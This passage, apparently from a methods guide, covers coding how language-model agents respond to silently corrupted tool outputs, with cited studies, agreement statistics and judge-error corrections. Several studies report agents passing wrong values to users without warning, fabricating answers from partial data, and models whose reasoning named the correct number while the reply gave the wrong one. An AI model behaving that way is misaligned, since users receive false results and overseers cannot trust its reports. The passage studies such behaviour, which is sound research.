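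Run E gets its label because head office has the wrong answer and the agent has told nobody, even though the manager got the right one. If the reply had admitted the mistake, the label would be flagged doubt, but the run would still count as an adoption. If the agent had written 39,000 only in a draft and corrected it before sending, the label would be silent correction.

*Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* gives a reason to read the agent's actions as well as its reply. It causes a failure in a lookup the agent needs before changing a record, then checks whether any information the agent legitimately obtained supports the change. In its airline tasks, agents could make unsupported changes and still complete the task. These lookup failures are loud faults, but scoring only the final answer would also miss unsupported changes made after a silent fault.

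Run F does not count as a refusal here because the agent gives a reason unrelated to the tool's accuracy. If the agent had added "and East's figure looks wrong anyway", the coder would label the run a refusal because distrust would be part of the stated reason. The coder labels a bare "I can't answer that" as "other", even if the agent's reasoning shows distrust, because the coder should not have to guess what the manager would have understood.

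### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for coding reasoning and warnings separately. They checked 25,659 final answers that adopted a corrupted value from web search or the code executor, and only 1,085 (4.2%) included a warning to the user. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote 727 of those warnings, and the rate falls to 1.5% without that model. Nearly every adoption in these two settings was a silent acceptance, except in Muse-Glimmer-30B's search runs, where about half came with a warning.

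The models may have noticed something wrong even when they gave no warning. For six of the models, Yang and colleagues had a judge read the reasoning attached to the final reply without seeing the reply. Warnings were judged separately, using only the reply. The table covers code-executor runs in which two Qwen models adopted a plausible wrong number.

| Model | Adopting runs | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct value | Reply warns the user |
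|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 355 | 312 (87.9%) | 259 (73.0%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 173 | 166 (96.0%) | 111 (64.2%) | 12 (6.9%) |

If the codebook counted reasoning as doubt, 312 of the smaller model's 355 silent acceptances would be recoded as flagged doubt, even though the model did not warn the user in any of them.

The 87.9% and 96.0% probably overstate how often the models spotted the fault, because the judge also counted remarks about formatting, rounding and failed execution as conflicts. The mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence, since in about two-thirds or more of these runs the model had written the right number and still gave the user the wrong one. The same two models mentioned conflicts less often in web search, in 49.9% and 59.3% of adopting runs, and they almost never warned the user there either (once in 1,401 runs).

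Comparing models on this measure is risky because Qwen provides its full reasoning, while GPT and Gemini provide only summaries, and often not even that. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite had a readable summary in three of its 214 adopting code-executor runs. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of the summaries that Yang and colleagues could read, but a summary may leave out a doubt that the full reasoning contained. The reasoning field therefore needs an "unavailable" value, separate from "no doubt".

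Of Muse's 87 adopting outputs with the code executor, 50 contained no separate answer addressed to the user, and Yang and colleagues left those out of the warning rate. Their prompt may also have affected how the model replied. It asked for a final-answer line and, with the code executor, told the model to use the tool to solve the problem. Such instructions give an agent little encouragement to comment on the tool, so an experimenter who wants to measure warnings should ask for an ordinary reply.

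### Telling silent correction from luck

If the agent in run D had read 459,000, never opened the ledger, and replied "30,000" anyway, its response would still count as silent correction, because the label depends only on the value and the reply. But the log would not show that the agent had corrected anything.

The same problem affects *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It starts with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from more than one article. It replaces one tool output that the answer depended on, then lets the agent continue with working tools. There were 3,175 such runs, covering three models and six kinds of altered output. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, and in 54.8% it did so without explicitly acknowledging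 that the earlier evidence was wrong.

The abstract leaves some doubt about what the second figure is a percentage of. The more natural reading is 54.8% of judged runs. In that case, about 63% of the correct answers came without an acknowledgement (54.8 / 87.5), and the agent answered correctly and acknowledged the error in 32.7% of judged runs. If the figure is instead a share of the correct answers, silent corrections make up about 48% of judged runs (0.548 × 87.5%). Either way, most of the recoveries are silent. The 3,175 is the number of altered runs, and the abstract doesn't say how many were judged, so multiplying it by either percentage could give a wrong count.

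It is less clear how many of these agents revised a belief. An agent may have noticed the bad output and searched again, picked up the right fact from a later tool call without noticing any conflict, or already known the answer from its training. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%, but some of that gap could reflect how much each model knows. The six kinds of altered output include missing and obviously irrelevant evidence, which agents often noticed. They usually did not notice fluent but wrong evidence, the kind closest to a silent fault.

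The log is the first place to look for evidence of a real correction. *ReTerm* (2026), which trains command-line agents, requires annotators to identify the steps containing the error, the correction and the confirmation before labeling a run "recovered". In run D, the error is the return of 459,000, and the correction is the switch to the ledger's 450,000. The confirmation would be a later step that supports the new figure. An experimenter may choose not to require a confirmation, but should require the step numbers of the error and the correction.

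The check must also have been capable of exposing the fault. In one of Tao and Yin's tasks, the tool returned "Control −0.145", which had the right number but the wrong group. The agent read the table again and answered "Treatment −0.145". A range check would not explain the correct answer, because the number was already right.

A second kind of evidence is the answer the agent would have given before it called the tool. *ToolGate* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about images, and made them give an answer immediately before and after a tool call. In 309 sampled calls, the agent had the right answer before the tool returned something wrong. The agent's answer became wrong in 43 of them (13.9%). In the other 266, the agent stayed right only by keeping the answer it already had. An experimenter can ask for the earlier answer in a separate copy of the run, so that the extra question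 doesn't influence the main run.

Invented data make this easier, because no model can have memorized the revenue of a store that does not exist. If an agent reports the correct lead of 30,000 without opening the ledger, the experimenter should first check whether that figure appears elsewhere in the agent's context. Questions with few possible answers offer less protection, because an agent that guesses which of four stores came first will be right a quarter of the time.

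If neither the log nor an earlier answer shows why an agent was right, paired runs can help. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares runs that start from the same task state, with the agent either attempting a recovery or carrying on. For the store task, the experimenter could save the run just after 459,000 arrives and continue 20 copies with the ledger open and 20 with it closed. If 16 agents answer correctly with the ledger and one without it, the ledger probably explains most of the corrections. If the numbers are 16 and 15, something else probably explains them. The comparison can explain the rate of correct answers in a group of runs, but not why any single agent was right.

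The report can then divide silent corrections into those where a check explains the answer, those where the agent already had the answer, and those that remain unexplained.

### How other studies' measures fit

Tao and Yin code both what the agent checked and what it answered, so their ToxicBench measures divide the runs differently. Each measure is a share of the runs in which the altered return reached the agent.

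| Measure | What it counts | In this codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The final reply names a specific anomaly or possible tool error | Flagged doubt, or refusal |
| Validation | The agent obtains new, relevant evidence from a tool after the fault | Not part of any label; needs its own field |
| Blind compliance | The agent adopts the fault with neither detection nor validation | Silent acceptance without a check |
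| Adoption after checking | The agent adopts the fault despite validation | Silent acceptance, or flagged doubt with the faulty value, after a check |
| Recovery | The agent gives the correct answer after detection or validation | Silent correction after a check, or flagged doubt with the correct value |

A correct answer with neither a check nor a stated doubt counts as a task success but not as a recovery, so the recovery rate excludes the silent corrections that are most likely to be luck. Validation is a looser measure than its name suggests, because the new evidence may also be corrupted.

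The next table gives GPT-5.4-mini's results on the 118 tasks in each software framework. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Framework | Blind compliance | Recovery | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| smolagents | 53% | 15% | 32% |
| AutoGen | 27% | 32% | 41% |

The last column can include correct answers without a check, adoptions after a check or with a warning, and unrelated mistakes. It is too large to ignore, especially for AutoGen. Counting everything other than blind compliance as resistance would misclassify some of these responses.

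Agents can keep adopting the fault even when blind compliance is zero. Tao and Yin ran three procedures that each gave the agent a second attempt, on three sets of tasks, and applied the fault to every eligible return. The scoring program found no blind compliance in any of the nine combinations, but agents adopted the wrong answer in 3% to 38% of runs, always after a check. Run B would probably not be labeled blind compliance either, because it includes a second call, but the manager still receives 39,000 without a warning.

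Tao and Yin's data also suggest that most corrections are silent. In 77 runs where the fault reached the agent, human coders found 60 recoveries but only one run in which the agent explicitly identified an anomaly, so at least 59 of the recoveries happened without the agent explicitly identifying one.

Kaynar and colleagues sort runs into three outcomes in RetryRealistic, a set of 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. A run is "correct", "fabricated" if the answer asserts wrong or unsupported values, or an "honest failure" if the agent says that the data is unavailable, states no result or gives no answer. Fabrication is broader than silent acceptance because it also includes values that the agent made up and mistakes unrelated to the fault. There is no separate outcome for a wrong value with a warning. Honest failure combines refusals with runs that fall under "other"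 in this codebook, such as those with no answer.

Most of the nine faults in RetryRealistic are loud. The clearest silent one returns only part of the data. It led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate of any fault, compared with 17.3% across all faults. To test whether the returned content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable.

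Another of their tests shows why it matters to separate wrong answers from missing ones. Stopping the agents from reasoning before acting barely changed the share of correct answers, which went from 45.6% to 45.5%. But fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and honest failures fell by about as much. Researchers who recorded only whether each answer was correct would have concluded that removing the reasoning did no harm.

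Kaynar and colleagues attribute much of the fabrication to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data without retrying or flagging it. They cite the 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data in which agents repeated the affected call at most once. A lack of retries is weaker evidence of acceptance than use of the faulty value, because an agent that distrusts a file may open a different one instead of rereading the first. Only 27.8% of the 554 runs ended in fabrication. Coders should not record silent acceptance just because an agent did not retry.

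### When ignoring the tool is the mistake

Soni's *ToolFailBench* counts as failure some of the behavior that a silent-fault experiment counts as correction. It tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks from five fields, including finance and cybersecurity. In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model would plausibly have guessed. The benchmark treats the returned value as true, so a model fails if it ignores that value and gives its own answer.

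Models ignored the tool's output most often in finance, where the questions are about topics such as share prices and company valuations. Excluding two models that called tools on nearly every task, the median rate was 12.24% of finance tasks and 0.68% of cybersecurity tasks. Soni suggests that the models' own guesses compete with the tool's figures in finance.

Suppose a model remembers a share price of 80, receives 95 from a tool, and answers 80. ToolFailBench records a failure. In a silent-fault experiment where 80 is the correct price and 95 is the fault, the same answer is a silent correction. The model may have seen the same text in both cases, and it could not tell from that text which price was correct. An agent that always preferred its memory would therefore do very well in the silent-fault experiment and very badly on ToolFailBench.

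A response should therefore not earn credit just for being labeled "silent correction". An experimenter who wants to reward good judgment can require that the agent saw sufficient counterevidence before it answered, as in run D. If that evidence is the agent's own knowledge, the experimenter should also run clean tasks in which the tool returns a surprising but true value, such as a share price that changed after the model's training ended. An agent that rejects the false prices and accepts the true ones has not simply relied on its memory, but it needs some evidence, such as a date or a second source, to tell them apart.

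## Checking that the coding is right

Two coders can apply the same codebook differently. If an agent replies "East was 39,000 ahead, a bigger lead than I expected", one coder may record a warning about the tool while the other does not. A language-model judge must also classify such replies, and it may repeat the same mistake in thousands of runs. The experimenter therefore needs to know how often the labels are wrong and whether mistakes are more common in some conditions than in others.

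### A procedure for human coders

1. At least two people label a few practice runs, compare their labels and clear up any rules they read differently. These runs do not count towards the results.
2. The experimenter hides the agent's name, the condition and any automatic labels, and mixes clean runs with faulted ones.
3. Each coder labels the runs alone.
4. The experimenter calculates how often the coders agree. Only then does another person settle the disagreements.
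5. The experimenter compares any automatic labeller with the settled labels, using runs that nobody consulted while building it.

In *SSCBench*, three reviewers practised on five runs and then separately labelled 120 faulted runs, without seeing the model, the condition or the automatic labels. Unless all three agreed on a label, a fourth person decided it, even when the vote was two to one. This check on the majority is sensible because two reviewers can misread a rule in the same way.

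Hiding the condition from coders takes care, because a coder who knows that East's revenue was 450,000 can see from the log that 459,000 is wrong. It helps to have different coders record doubt and record the value. The coder who records doubt needs only the tool return and the reply, not the correct figure. The coder who records the value can use the same list, containing both 30,000 and 39,000, for clean and faulted runs. Some clues may remain. Tao and Yin removed the names of their procedures from the runs, but acknowledge that the content of a run could still reveal which procedure the agent had followed.

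Their results also show why the last step needs fresh runs. Their first scoring program matched human judgments of whether the answer was correct in 173 of 240 runs (72%). After they used those runs to repair the program, it matched in 238 of the same 240 (99%). On 200 runs of tasks they had not used in development, it matched in 192 (96%), which is a better guide to how it performs on new data.

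A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare label. Suppose a judge finds doubt in 50 of 1,000 runs, and people check all 50 along with 100 of the other 950. They confirm 40 of the 50 and find two doubts that the judge missed. Each of the 100 runs stands for 9.5 runs that the judge did not flag, so the judge probably missed about 19 doubts in all and found 40 of 59 (68%). Counting only the two observed misses would give 40 of 42 (95%), which is too high.

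### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of runs to which two coders give the same label. It can be misleadingly high for a rare label, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree whatever they read. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, pₑ, is what the coders would reach if they assigned labels to runs at random, with each coder using each label as often as they did in the actual coding. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for three or more coders.

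Suppose two coders each record doubt in 10 of 100 runs, but only five of those runs are ones where both record it. They both record no doubt in 85 runs, so their raw agreement is 90%. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Tao and Yin had two people label the same 240 runs. The table compares two of the labels, and you can calculate its chance column from the other two columns.

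| Label | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent adopted the wrong value | 98.8% | 95.5% | 0.721 |
| Agent named an anomaly | 85.8% | 84.4% | 0.091 |

The coders' 85.8% agreement is barely above the 84.4% they would have reached by assigning their labels at random. Naming an anomaly was rare, but that alone does not explain the low kappa, because adoption was also rare and the coders still agreed on most cases of it. They seem to have had different ideas of what counts as naming an anomaly.

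Agreement can also vary between groups of runs. The same two coders judged whether each run's final answer was correct. They agreed on 94% of the runs from the main comparison, but on only 62.5% of the runs with a different model, framework and set of tasks. Experimenters who compare models should therefore report agreement for each model.

### Agreement does not prove that labels are correct

Coders can agree because they all make the same mistake. Gurram had three people label 100 runs as correct or incorrect. All three agreed on 91, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.877. But the reference answers they used only described the tasks. One was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't give the right temperature.

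Gurram also scored the runs with a validator, a program that compares each run with the output the simulated tools should have given. It could score 85 of the 100 runs and disagreed with the human majority on 18 of them. Gurram checked those 18 against the correct tool output, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the human majority in none. The other two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had just described a plausible result. In four others, the coders had marked a correct refusal as wrong because the reference assumed the agent would act, for instance by booking an event in an occupied slot.

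The validator's kappa with the human majority was only 0.53, so anyone who treated the human labels as the truth would have rejected the more accurate method. High agreement shows that coders read the same material in the same way. The experimenter can check whether they read it correctly by giving them the correct and faulty values and mixing in a few invented replies whose labels are beyond dispute.

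### Reports of problems in clean runs

Kraishan used a judge to decide whether an agent treated a tool result as a problem. The judge was given one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether the trial contained a fault. It labelled clean trials in the same way, using a call from the middle of the run.

The first version of the coding had three labels: no reaction, acknowledging a problem, and noticing something odd but explaining it away. Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing the judge's labels, and kappa was only 0.47. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, Kraishan saw an acknowledgement where the judge saw the agent explaining the problem away. A reply such as "East's figure is unusually high, probably because of the spring sale" could fit either label, because it points out the odd figure and also offers a reason for it.

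Kraishan then reduced the coding to a yes-or-no question, whether the agent treated the result as a problem. This removes the 19 disagreements and leaves 13 among the 92 trials that both had coded, for an agreement of 85.9% and a kappa of 0.69. However, "yes" now includes agents that noticed the error but then persuaded themselves that the result was fine, so it does not show that the agent warned the user.

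| Trials | Number | Agent treated the result as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud fault | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| Silent fault | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| Clean, and the call succeeded | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The 58.8% probably overstates how often agents notice silent faults, because the judge also recorded a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded and no fault was injected. Some reports in the silent-fault trials were therefore probably unrelated to the fault. If unrelated reports are equally common with and without a fault, 73.2% of the silent-fault trials would have had no report without the fault, and the fault prompted a report in about 44% of those ((58.8 − 26.8) / 73.2). The same calculation gives 88% for loud faults, so the false-alarm rate matters much more for silent faults.

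The clean trials are an imperfect baseline because most faults occurred earlier in the run than the call the judge examined in a clean trial. Recording which call received the fault and examining the corresponding call in the clean run would give a closer match.

Some reports in clean runs are also justified. Kraishan's simulated environments produce real errors of their own, such as a failed login or an insufficient balance. When a clean call returned one of these, agents acknowledged it 90% of the time. Kraishan left those trials out of the 26.8%. If they make up all of the other 78 clean trials, including them would have raised the rate to about 40% and made the agents look far more prone to false alarms.

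An experimenter can deal with this by having someone check every problem an agent reports in a clean run. If East's ledger really has no sales for 31 March, the agent was right to tell the manager. The remaining reports are either false alarms by the agent or mistakes by the judge, and a person can usually tell which by reading the reply.

Coding from text can also affect comparisons between models. Kraishan compared pairs of similar models in which only one reasons at length before answering. Across 450 pairs of trials, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 points less often. They may have noticed fewer problems, or they may have worked through their doubts in their reasoning and written less afterwards, which would also lower their score.

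### Three scoring methods, three effects

Gurram's main experiment shows how much the scoring method can change a result. It has 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models. Both runs in a pair used the same model and task, but only one had a fault. The fault was a wrong argument in the agent's first tool call, so the size of the effect may not apply to faults that alter what a tool returns. The comparison between scoring methods is still informative, because each method scored the same runs.

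| Scoring method | Wrong without the fault | Wrong with the fault | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 points |
| Panel of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 points |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 points |

According to the text matching, the fault helped the agents slightly. But that method accepted any answer that shared certain words with the reference. If the reference is "Weather analysis for London", a report on Manchester can pass because it contains "weather".

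The panel of judges had the same uninformative references and marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong even without a fault, so few answers could go from right to wrong. The panel did pass one check. In 351 pairs, the agent ran no tool in either run, so the fault could not have had an effect, and the panel's estimate was close to zero (−2.8 points, with an interval that includes zero). The panel was therefore missing a real effect rather than inventing a false one, but the amount it missed varied by model. For DeepSeek-V3, it estimated that the fault reduced errors by 6.3 points, while the validator found an increase of 32.6 points.

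The validator is stricter than a check of the final answer because it also fails a run if the agent never repeats the call with the right argument. This was the reported reason for failure in 157 of the 286 pairs that were right without the fault and wrong with it. But in 135 of those 157, the answer also contained values that the correct data did not support, so most of these failures involved real errors in what the user read.

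Better instructions can help a judge, but they also need testing. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, kappa with the human majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 on the same 100 runs. Gurram wrote the best prompt after looking at those runs, so it might do worse on new ones.

### Why values are easier to label than doubt

The next table shows how well automatic labels matched human ones in three studies of altered returns. "Cases found" means the runs that both people and the automatic labeller labelled positive.

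| Study | Label | Runs | Agreement | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, web search | Adoption | 200 | 98.5% | 28 of 31 |
| Yang and colleagues, sub-agent | Adoption | 126 | 94.4% | – |
| *SSCBench* | Adoption | 120 | 92.5% | – |
| Tao and Yin | Adoption | 77 | 97.4% | 12 of 14 |
| Tao and Yin | Named an anomaly | 77 | 98.7% | 0 of 1 |

The last row has the highest agreement, although the program failed to find the only case. In an earlier check on 120 runs, it found 3% of the cases in which people saw the agent name an anomaly. Overall agreement is a poor measure of accuracy on a rare label, so a validation report should also give the number of cases the labeller found and the number it wrongly added.

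The same caution applies to the first row. Yang and colleagues had three people label the 200 search runs without seeing the judge's labels. All three agreed on whether the agent had adopted the value in 188 runs. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.857, and the judge's kappa with their majority label was 0.940. But only 31 of the runs were adoptions, so a judge that never recorded adoption would have agreed with people in 84.5% of runs. The judge made three errors, all missed adoptions. This is a good result, but it rests on 31 cases and doesn't cover the judge's separate label for warnings.

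Adoption is easier to label because the coder can compare the answer with a short list. In the store task, the coder checks whether the reported lead is 39,000. If the answer is a number in a fixed place, a program can make the comparison, as Yang and colleagues' program did for the code executor. Human agreement is also high. In *SSCBench*, the three reviewers had a kappa of 0.972 for adoption before disagreements were settled.

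No codebook can list every way of expressing doubt, so the coder still has to decide whether a remark such as "that seems high" meets the rules for a warning. Values can also be hard to code correctly when agents answer in free text. Tao and Yin's first scoring program missed 64 of 193 answers that people judged correct.

Automatic labellers can also record a fault as adopted when it was only present. *SSCBench* tested several labellers on the 120 faulted runs and 40 clean ones. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of recorded adoptions that are real with the share of real adoptions that the labeller finds. A perfect score is 1. The last two columns count the runs that each labeller wrongly recorded as adoption, and the totals vary because some labellers did not label every run.

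| Labeller | F1 | Wrong in faulted runs without adoption | Wrong in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the log and the task's rules | 0.64 | 15 of 22 | 3 of 39 |
| Same judge, also told what the fault was and what contradicts it | 0.82 | 16 of 20 | 5 of 32 |
| AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed runs, adapted to the task | 0.82 | 16 of 30 | 8 of 39 |
| Program that flags departures from patterns in clean data | 0.77 | 29 of 32 | 0 of 40 |

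The program in the last row makes no mistakes on clean runs, but it wrongly flags nearly every faulted run in which the agent did not adopt the fault, because it detects bad data regardless of how the agent responds. Checking it only on clean runs would miss these errors. A validation sample therefore needs faulted runs that the agent handled well, such as the silent correction in which the agent replaced 459,000 with the ledger's figure.

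### Correcting the rate for a judge's errors

If the experimenter knows how often the judge is wrong, a formula can correct the overall rate. It needs two measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge finds. Specificity is the share of other runs that it correctly leaves out. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the observed rate p combines the true cases that the judge finds with the other runs that it wrongly includes:

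p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate, θ, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this to language-model judges, estimating both measures from runs that people have labelled.

Suppose a judge labels 40% of runs as silent acceptance, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected rate is:

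(0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 = 28.6%

The correction is large because the judge wrongly labels many other runs as silent acceptances. If 286 of 1,000 runs are silent acceptances, the judge correctly labels about 257 of them. It also mislabels a fifth of the other 714, or about 143, so more than a third of the about 400 runs it labels as silent acceptances are something else.

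The correction can also raise a rate. Yang and colleagues' judge found 28 of the 31 adoptions in the validation sample and had no false positives, which gives a sensitivity of 0.903 and a specificity of 1. The formula then raises the adoption rate for plausible faults in web search from 68.0% to 75%. But with only 31 cases, the true sensitivity could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.97, which puts the corrected rate between 70% and 91%. This is only an illustration, because the judge's sensitivity may be different for plausible faults than for the whole sample.

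Any confidence interval for a corrected rate should include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, includes it by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws a new set of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity, then recalculates the corrected rate.

Another way to correct the rate is to take the human rate in a checked sample and add the judge's rate in the remaining runs minus its rate in the sample. If people find silent acceptance in 29% of the sample, and the judge finds it in 42% of the sample and 40% of the rest, the estimate is 29 + (40 − 42) = 27%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version called PPI++, which multiplies the difference by a weight chosen to reduce random error. The checked sample must be representative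 of the runs that the rate covers, so a sample from one agent cannot be used to correct another agent's rate.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula requires a judge that does better than guessing, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better the judge does. The standard error is inversely proportional to this denominator, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by 1.4 points when the denominator is 0.70 and by 5 points when it is 0.20.

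Sensitivity and specificity also have to be measured on the faulted runs. The pattern-checking program from *SSCBench* recorded adoption in 103 of the 120 faulted runs (85.8%), while people found it in 88 (73.3%). The program's sensitivity was 0.84 (74 of 88). If an experimenter took its specificity from the clean runs, where it was perfect, the corrected adoption rate would be an impossible 102%. In faulted runs without adoption, its specificity was 0.09 (3 of 32). Using that value makes the denominator of the correction slightly negative, so no correction would make this program useful for measuring adoption.

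A result below zero is also a warning. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 labels only 15% of runs as silent acceptance, the formula gives about −7%. Even if no runs were silent acceptances, we would expect this judge to label 20% of them that way by mistake, and any real ones would raise that share. Its specificity in these runs is therefore probably higher than 0.80, unless the difference is due to chance.

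If the judge finds no cases, the formula has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, concludes that only independent human labels can then put a limit on the true rate. It also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity of about 0.2 is the share of error patterns the judge found, but its observed rate is measured over conversation turns. Likewise, in a silent-fault experiment, a sensitivity measured on single sentences cannot correct a rate measured over whole runs.

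Perhaps the most serious problem for comparisons is a judge whose error rates vary with the model or the fault. Suppose two agents each silently accept the fault in 30% of runs. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for the first agent, which writes long and cautious replies, and 0.95 for the second. The observed rates are then 41% and 30.5%. Correcting both with the average specificity of 0.875 gives 37% and 23%, which widens the gap from 10.5 to about 14 points even though the true rates are equal. Correcting each rate with the judge's specificity for that agent gives 30% for both.

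This kind of error affected one of Tao and Yin's comparisons. In the check on 200 runs, their program missed eight correct answers, six of them from the procedure in which a second attempt verifies the first answer. On the 20 faulted tasks in the main part of that check, the program scored this procedure at 80% and a plain second attempt at 100%, while people scored both at 100%. Scoring errors may therefore explain some of the gap between these procedures in the full set of 118 tasks, even though the program's overall agreement with people was 96%.

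Sensitivity can also vary with the type of fault and the evidence available. AgentRx found 93% of adoptions in *SSCBench* when the agent had seen the counterevidence early, but only 9% when the agent never saw it, so a single sensitivity would be wrong for both groups. The study of scientific reviews assumed that its judge's error rates also hold for pairs of comments by two human reviewers, but its human-labelled sample included no such pairs. The study calls this assumption plausible but untested.

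*Causal Judge Evaluation* reports tests in which the corrected rate stayed accurate when positive cases were more or less common in the checked sample than among the unchecked cases. An experimenter can therefore include extra silent acceptances in the checked sample to measure sensitivity well, provided that they are no easier or harder for the judge to label than other silent acceptances.

The safest approach is to have people label a sample from every combination of model and fault type that the report compares, and to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. If that takes too many labels, the experimenter can test whether the error rates are similar across groups before pooling them. If the error rates clearly differ, or the judge is barely better than guessing, it is better to calculate the reported rate using only human labels from a random sample.

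## How design choices change the acceptance rate

Even when every label is right, the same runs can give an acceptance rate of 32% or 70%, depending on what the experimenter counts and what they divide by. The choice of faults and tasks can change the rate just as much.

### One set of runs, five rates

Suppose an experimenter schedules 200 faulted runs, ten for each of 20 tasks like the store question. The altered return reaches the agent in 160 runs, eight per task. In the other 40, the agent never makes the call that would trigger the fault, so those runs get no label. The rest of this section uses these invented data as its example.

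| Response | Runs | Runs that use the faulty value |
|---|---|---|
| Silent acceptance | 64 | 64 |
| Silent correction | 48 | 0 |
| Flagged doubt | 32 | 20 |
| Refusal | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 160 | 84 |

A report could call any of the following figures the acceptance rate:

| Rate | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 64 / 200 | How often does a task with this faulty tool end in a wrong value and no warning? |
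| 40% | 64 / 160 | Once the agent has read the wrong value, how often does it use it without a warning? |
| 44.4% | 64 / 144 | The same, but only for runs in which the agent does not refuse |
| 52.5% | 84 / 160 | How often does the agent use the wrong value, with or without a warning? |
| 70% | 112 / 160 | How often does the user hear nothing about the fault? |

For a study of how agents respond to a wrong value, 40% is the best main figure because the agent read the wrong value in all 160 runs. The 32% figure suits a study of the total damage from a faulty tool, but it falls whenever the agent calls the tool less often, for any reason.

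Excluding refusals can make a cautious agent look worse. If the agent had refused in 56 runs instead of 16, with 40 fewer silent corrections, the acceptance rate would have risen from 44.4% to 61.5% (64 / 104), although the agent would have accepted the same number of faults. The 70% includes 48 runs in which the user got the right answer. That figure matters most to the tool's maintainers, who need to know that the tool is broken.

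Yang and colleagues use two of these denominators in one study. For web search, they divide by the runs in which the wrong answer appeared in a tool return, but for the code executor they divide by all scheduled runs. A code-executor run therefore counts as a non-adoption if the agent never used the executor or gave no readable answer. Only 263 of the 25,200 code-executor runs had unreadable answers or technical errors, and excluding them would raise mean adoption of the plausible faults from 35.5% to about 36%.

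The denominator matters much more in their smaller test of 90 search questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Runs with delivery | Adoption, of runs with delivery | Adoption, of all 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 59.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 52.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 49.2% | 35.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest adoption rate among runs with delivery and ties for the lowest among all runs. Grok 4.6 goes from lowest to highest. (With so few questions, neither order is certain. The 95% intervals for these two models' rates among runs with delivery overlap widely.)

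In a more extreme example from Gurram, Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so there was rarely a call to corrupt, and its error rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the fault, so the small increase is not evidence of robustness.

### The mix of faults

An overall rate is an average of the rates for each kind of fault, weighted by how many runs each kind contributes. For two kinds, with shares w₁ and w₂ and adoption rates a₁ and a₂:

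overall rate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

Take the web-search averages from Yang and colleagues, 68.0% for confusable wrong answers and 12.6% for unrelated ones. Two experimenters could combine these faults in opposite proportions:

80% confusable, 20% unrelated: 0.8 × 68.0 + 0.2 × 12.6 = 56.9%

20% confusable, 80% unrelated: 0.2 × 68.0 + 0.8 × 12.6 = 23.7%

The agents' behavior is the same in both calculations. Readers would be impressed if a developer reported a fall from 57% to 24% after retraining a model, but a change in the test set could produce the same fall.

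Changing the mix of faults can even change which of two models has the higher overall rate. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 72.0% of the confusable answers and 21.7% of the invented ones, while Gemma-4-31B adopted 66.0% and 39.1%. If 80% of the faults are confusable and 20% invented, GPT-5.4-mini has the slightly higher overall rate, 62% against 61%. With equal numbers of each, Gemma-4-31B has the higher rate, 53% against 47%.

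The 40% in the invented dataset hides a similar difference. Suppose 15 of the 20 tasks use a 2% offset and the other five use a sign flip:

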